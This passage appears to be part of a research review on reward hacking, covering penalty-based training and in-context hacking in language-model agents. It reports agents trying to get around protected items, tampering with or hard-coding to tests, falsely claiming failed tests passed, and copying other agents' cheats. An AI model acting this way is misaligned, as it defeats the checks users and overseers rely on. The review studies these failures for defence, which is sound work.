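All three policies did far worse than the base policy without a penalty, but better than it with the occupancy penalty. With that penalty, they closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The occupancy penalty's advantage over the action penalty is clearest in glucose, where the action penalty gave no improvement on the base policy. In traffic, the action penalty did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty.

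These figures use the best value of λ for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy can't do that, and the full results show how much a wrong choice can lower the true reward. In the pandemic task, halving the best λ lowered it from −11.17 to −27.16, far below the base policy's. In the glucose task, only three of the seven values tried beat the base policy.

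The theorem's formula does not settle the choice of λ. The best λ in the pandemic task was 0.02σ, which the formula would give only for a correlation above 0.999. In the glucose task, the largest λ tested was σ, a penalty so strong that no policy can score above the base policy on the penalized objective. Perfect training would have given the base policy's result of −72.6, but the actual result was −113.3. The theorem still holds, so the loss must come from approximations in training, such as the discriminator's estimates.

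For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing actions amounts to comparing occupancy, because its actions don't affect which prompts come next. Developers already penalize the KL divergence from the original model when they train chatbots on human preferences. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested a small language model, switching from KL to χ² raised the true reward only from 16.81 to 16.94. The base model scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered that to 9.16. The researchers expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter again for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

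### Training for the worst case

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that choosing λ by the true reward is infeasible in practice. They also found that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still entered states that the base policy never visits. In theory the penalty for entering these states is unlimited, but the discriminator had not been trained enough to recognize them. When they trained it for longer, the policies spent much less time in those states. This is close to the danger that Pan and colleagues described, since the discriminator acts as a detector and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

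Their alternative is to assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to the proxy, and to train the policy for the worst of them. In the notation above, the guaranteed gain becomes

G ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

For the policy with r = 0.6, P = 1.8 and χ² = 4, this guarantees 0.38 instead of 0.33. But both bounds become positive when P exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), so the new one gives a stronger guarantee but doesn't cover any more policies.

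In the experiments, the new method had the best worst-case reward and a true reward competitive with that of the older method. The first result is unsurprising, because the method trains for the worst case. Liu and colleagues choose r by the worst-case reward, which a designer can calculate without knowing the true reward. They concede that there is still no principled way to find the right r. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee fails. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, their discriminator found no unvisited states for any policy, but they acknowledge that it may have missed them.

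## Reward hacking while a language model is in use

Occupancy penalties and worst-case training act on a policy during training. A language model's behaviour can also drift after training, because its output may change a file, a web page or a conversation that then becomes part of its next input. According to later papers, Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that this feedback loop can lead to in-context reward hacking, which arises through the model's input while its weights stay fixed.

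### Why one answer is not enough

Wan and colleagues define the failure formally. An agent receives an instruction u and then alternates between actions and observations. Let τₜ be the record of everything up to step t, and suppose that people score this record for helpfulness, R_h, and for safety, R_s. In-context reward hacking has occurred by step t if

R_h(u, τₜ) > R_h(u, τ₁) and R_s(u, τₜ) < R_s(u, τ₁).

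In words, the agent has become more helpful than it was at its first step, but less safe.

At the first step, each inequality compares a number with itself, so neither can hold. A test that grades a single answer to each prompt therefore can't detect this failure, however many prompts it contains. If an agent scores 5, 6 and 8 for helpfulness over three steps and 9, 9 and 6 for safety, a one-step test records only the initial scores of 5 and 9.

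The definition concerns whether an agent becomes less safe, not how unsafe it is. It therefore covers an agent that becomes more helpful while going from extremely safe to very safe, but not one that is reckless from the start and stays equally reckless.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played Wordle in runs of ten games, keeping their memory between games, with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often played several games before looking up the solution, and after the first time they almost always did it again. A test with one fresh game per run would have missed many of these cases.

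### Tweets and to-do lists

Wan and colleagues distinguish two forms of in-context reward hacking. In output-refinement, the model keeps rewriting a text in response to feedback. For example, their agent revises its last tweet each round to attract more engagement. Its instruction leaves out civility, much as one of the COVID proxies left out political cost.

They scored each tweet with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and calculated a rank correlation for each run:

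κ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Here n is the number of tweets, C is the number of pairs in which the later tweet is more toxic, and D is the number in which it is less toxic. Toxicity counts as growing if κ is above zero. It grew in 76% of GPT-4's runs and 85% of Llama-3.1-405B's, although judging by the percentages, there were only about 20 Llama runs. If toxicity rose and fell at random, κ would be above zero in about half the runs, so GPT-3.5's 54.54% is close to chance, even though its average correlation was significantly positive.

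This measure shows the direction of the drift but not its size. Toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06 give a κ of 0.67, yet all four tweets would be mild.

In policy-refinement, the agent changes its strategy in response to what happens. Wan and colleagues tested this with ToolEmu, a set of tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. In one run, the user asked the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent tried to delete an item called "English Test preparation" and got an error because the item was protected. It then tried to change the item's status to get around the protection. The first attempt followed from an ordinary reading of the request, and only the response to the error was unsafe.

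GPT-4, used as the judge, detected unsafe behaviour in 31.69% of GPT-3.5's runs and 22.22% of GPT-4's. To test whether errors caused the unsafe behaviour, Wan and colleagues varied the maximum number of simulated errors per run.

| Maximum errors | Unsafe runs, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe runs, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 32% | 4.08% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 behaved much worse when the cap rose from 0 to 2, but GPT-4 did not, because it tended to stop when it could not finish the task safely. Wan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 improved at a cap of 3 because so many errors in a row made it give up early. That explanation would require the third error to arrive before the agent had reacted badly to the second. The percentages are consistent with about 50 runs per setting, so the rise to 32% amounts to eleven runs.

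In the top row, one run in ten was unsafe even without errors, and the judge flags any unsafe action, whether or not the agent began more safely. The figures of 31.69% and 22.22% therefore probably include some failures that do not meet the formal definition.

### Asking the model for the missing rules

Wan and colleagues' remedy, LCO, leaves the model's weights alone. It works in four steps:

1. Before starting, the model lists a few specific safety rules for the task, such as not deleting protected files, and LCO adds them to the instruction.
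2. The model drafts several candidate tweets or actions, five by default.
3. Perspective scores the tweets, or GPT-4o the actions. The model then combines good candidates and rewrites poor ones.
4. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks the rules, the agent stops.

The table compares LCO with no defence and with Goal Priority, a prompt that simply tells the model to put safety above helpfulness.

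| Model | Toxicity grew: no defence | Goal Priority | LCO | Unsafe runs: no defence | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.54% | 42.10% | 46.15% | 31.69% | 6.99% | 6.99% |
| GPT-4 | 76.00% | 70.00% | 36.73% | 22.22% | 16.23% | 6.99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.75% | 35.00% | 42.85% | 21.53% | 17.36% | 4.17% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.00% | 70.00% | 52.63% | 33.10% | 14.58% | 6.29% |

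LCO did better than having no defence in every case, and with GPT-4 it did much better than the prompt. With GPT-3.5, however, the prompt matched or beat LCO on both measures and scored higher on helpfulness (8.41 against 6.24 out of 10). LCO also needs much more computation. With five candidates, a task took about 34 model calls instead of 5 and used nearly seven times as many tokens.

The exact size of the gains is doubtful because two tables report different unsafe rates for LCO. The main results list 6.99% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a second table, which reports tests of LCO's separate parts, lists 2.08% and 0.69% respectively for the full method. Every other figure for LCO on these models is the same in both tables. The percentages fit about 144 runs, which would mean ten unsafe runs for GPT-3.5 in the first table and three in the second.

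The evaluation also depends on models to judge other models. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 92.5% of the time when choosing a safe and effective action, but a different model, GPT-4, counted the unsafe runs. For tweets, LCO selects candidates partly by their Perspective scores, and the evaluation then measures toxicity with Perspective. A toxic tweet that the classifier wrongly scored as harmless would therefore look like a success. All four models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

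The most useful result may be that the first step achieved so much alone. In the second table, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 2.08% of runs with only its own list of rules and in 0.69% with the full method, a difference of about two runs. GPT-4 could evidently name the relevant risks when asked, but did not reliably take them into account while pursuing the goal.

### When author and judge share a history

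Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition that leaves out side effects in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They gave a model and human readers the same scoring guide and counted it as reward hacking when their scores diverged. The model's score is then a faulty measure of the quality it is supposed to track, whereas in the tweet task engagement may really improve while something else gets worse.

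The experiment began with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. After five edits of each essay, three human annotators with a background in the humanities scored each draft. No annotator saw more than one draft from the same sequence of edits.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores had fallen by the last edit. The judge and the human readers agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human readers scored its later drafts higher too.

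The gap depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge copies could see. It was clear when both saw the same number, and larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant, though a sample of 23 essays per setting could miss a real difference.

Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because a third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each draft without seeing any history, and its scores stayed close to those of the human readers. Seeing earlier drafts might lead a judge to score later ones as improvements, but that alone should have inflated the scores in the unequal settings as well. Some aspect of the shared history seems to matter, but the experiment does not show which.

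The problem also occurs outside subjectively scored tasks such as essay writing. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, reported that GPT-4o and o1-preview could game a task's specification after repeatedly reflecting on it, without any training on such tasks.

### Giving up a correct program

Programming allows a more objective measurement, since hidden tests can show whether a program is right. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 problems and swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each, making both tests wrong. A model wrote a program and then revised it eight times, each time after being shown one visible test that its latest program had failed.

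This is a problem when the model's first program is correct. A correct program passes all the true tests, so any failures reported to the model are false.

GPT-5 wrote correct programs 82.4% of the time at first, 71.4% after one round of feedback and 78.1% after eight. This apparent recovery depends partly on when the experiment stopped. GPT-5 often changed a program to satisfy a false test, failed a true test as a result, and changed the program back. Its score therefore rose and fell between rounds, and was 75.0% after seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it improved over successive rounds when all the tests were true.

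The changes were often hard to spot. In one of the more obvious cases, a false test required a program to classify 0 as prime, and the model added a line that returned "True" for 0. For most models, Chen and colleagues found such hard-coded answers less often than what they call semantic drift, in which the program starts solving a different problem. The model apparently infers from the false test that it misread the original instructions.

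Whether that counts as reward hacking is debatable. The program does better on a visible test and worse on the real task, as with any misspecified proxy. But a model that revises its reading of the problem is mistakenly giving more weight to the test than to the written instructions, rather than exploiting a loophole as an agent does when it gets around a protected item.

Training on true feedback made models more likely to make this mistake. Chen and colleagues counted the revisions that newly satisfied a false test while still passing the true visible ones. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 to 855 after reinforcement learning, and about half of the 855 were hard-coded answers. When the training data also included false feedback, the count fell to 85. This lowered the score on a separate programming benchmark by about half a percentage point. Training and evaluation both created false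 feedback by swapping outputs, so the gain may not extend to other kinds.

### Repeated failure and the urge to cheat

The error caps suggested that setbacks can push a model towards unsafe behaviour. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside models. They had three models write stories in which 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, went well or badly. No story involved cheating. They averaged the models' internal activations for each kind of story and called the difference between the averages the "task badness" direction. Activity along this direction rose when a message reported more failed attempts, up to about ten, but not when it reported a longer running time.

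They next gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests, which the models could pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the activation over the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the tampering, task badness fell nearly to its level on solvable tasks.

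In 73% of the honest runs, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no fixed level reliably signalled cheating. The size of the rise in task badness distinguished honest runs from cheating ones better, with an AUROC of 0.77. A monitor would therefore need to track task badness over the course of a run.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested for a causal effect by subtracting the direction from the model's activations while it worked. This lowered Qwen's cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then reported that failed tests had passed, which a count of cheating alone would miss.

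These doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so task badness probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. The pattern also varied between models. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating on the impossible coding task but not on another task, whose instructions left unclear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in runs where the model cheated.

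### Cheating that spreads between agents

A feedback loop can also run through several agents, when one agent's output becomes another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test and an explicit rule against cheating to pass it. Agents could follow the rule by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the faulty test.

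Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, while in teams 33% did so in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a statement in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

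Wan and colleagues' formula would miss much of this because it compares a single agent's later steps with its first. If an agent copies a cheat in its first submission, there is no safer first step to compare with.

Agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

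It is less clear how far the habit carries over. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, which suggests that most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, none of it labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would appear in ordinary use.

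Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested earlier models with another kind of cheat, a file that makes failed tests appear to pass. After seeing three programs from an agent that had learned this trick in training, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 51.5% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.
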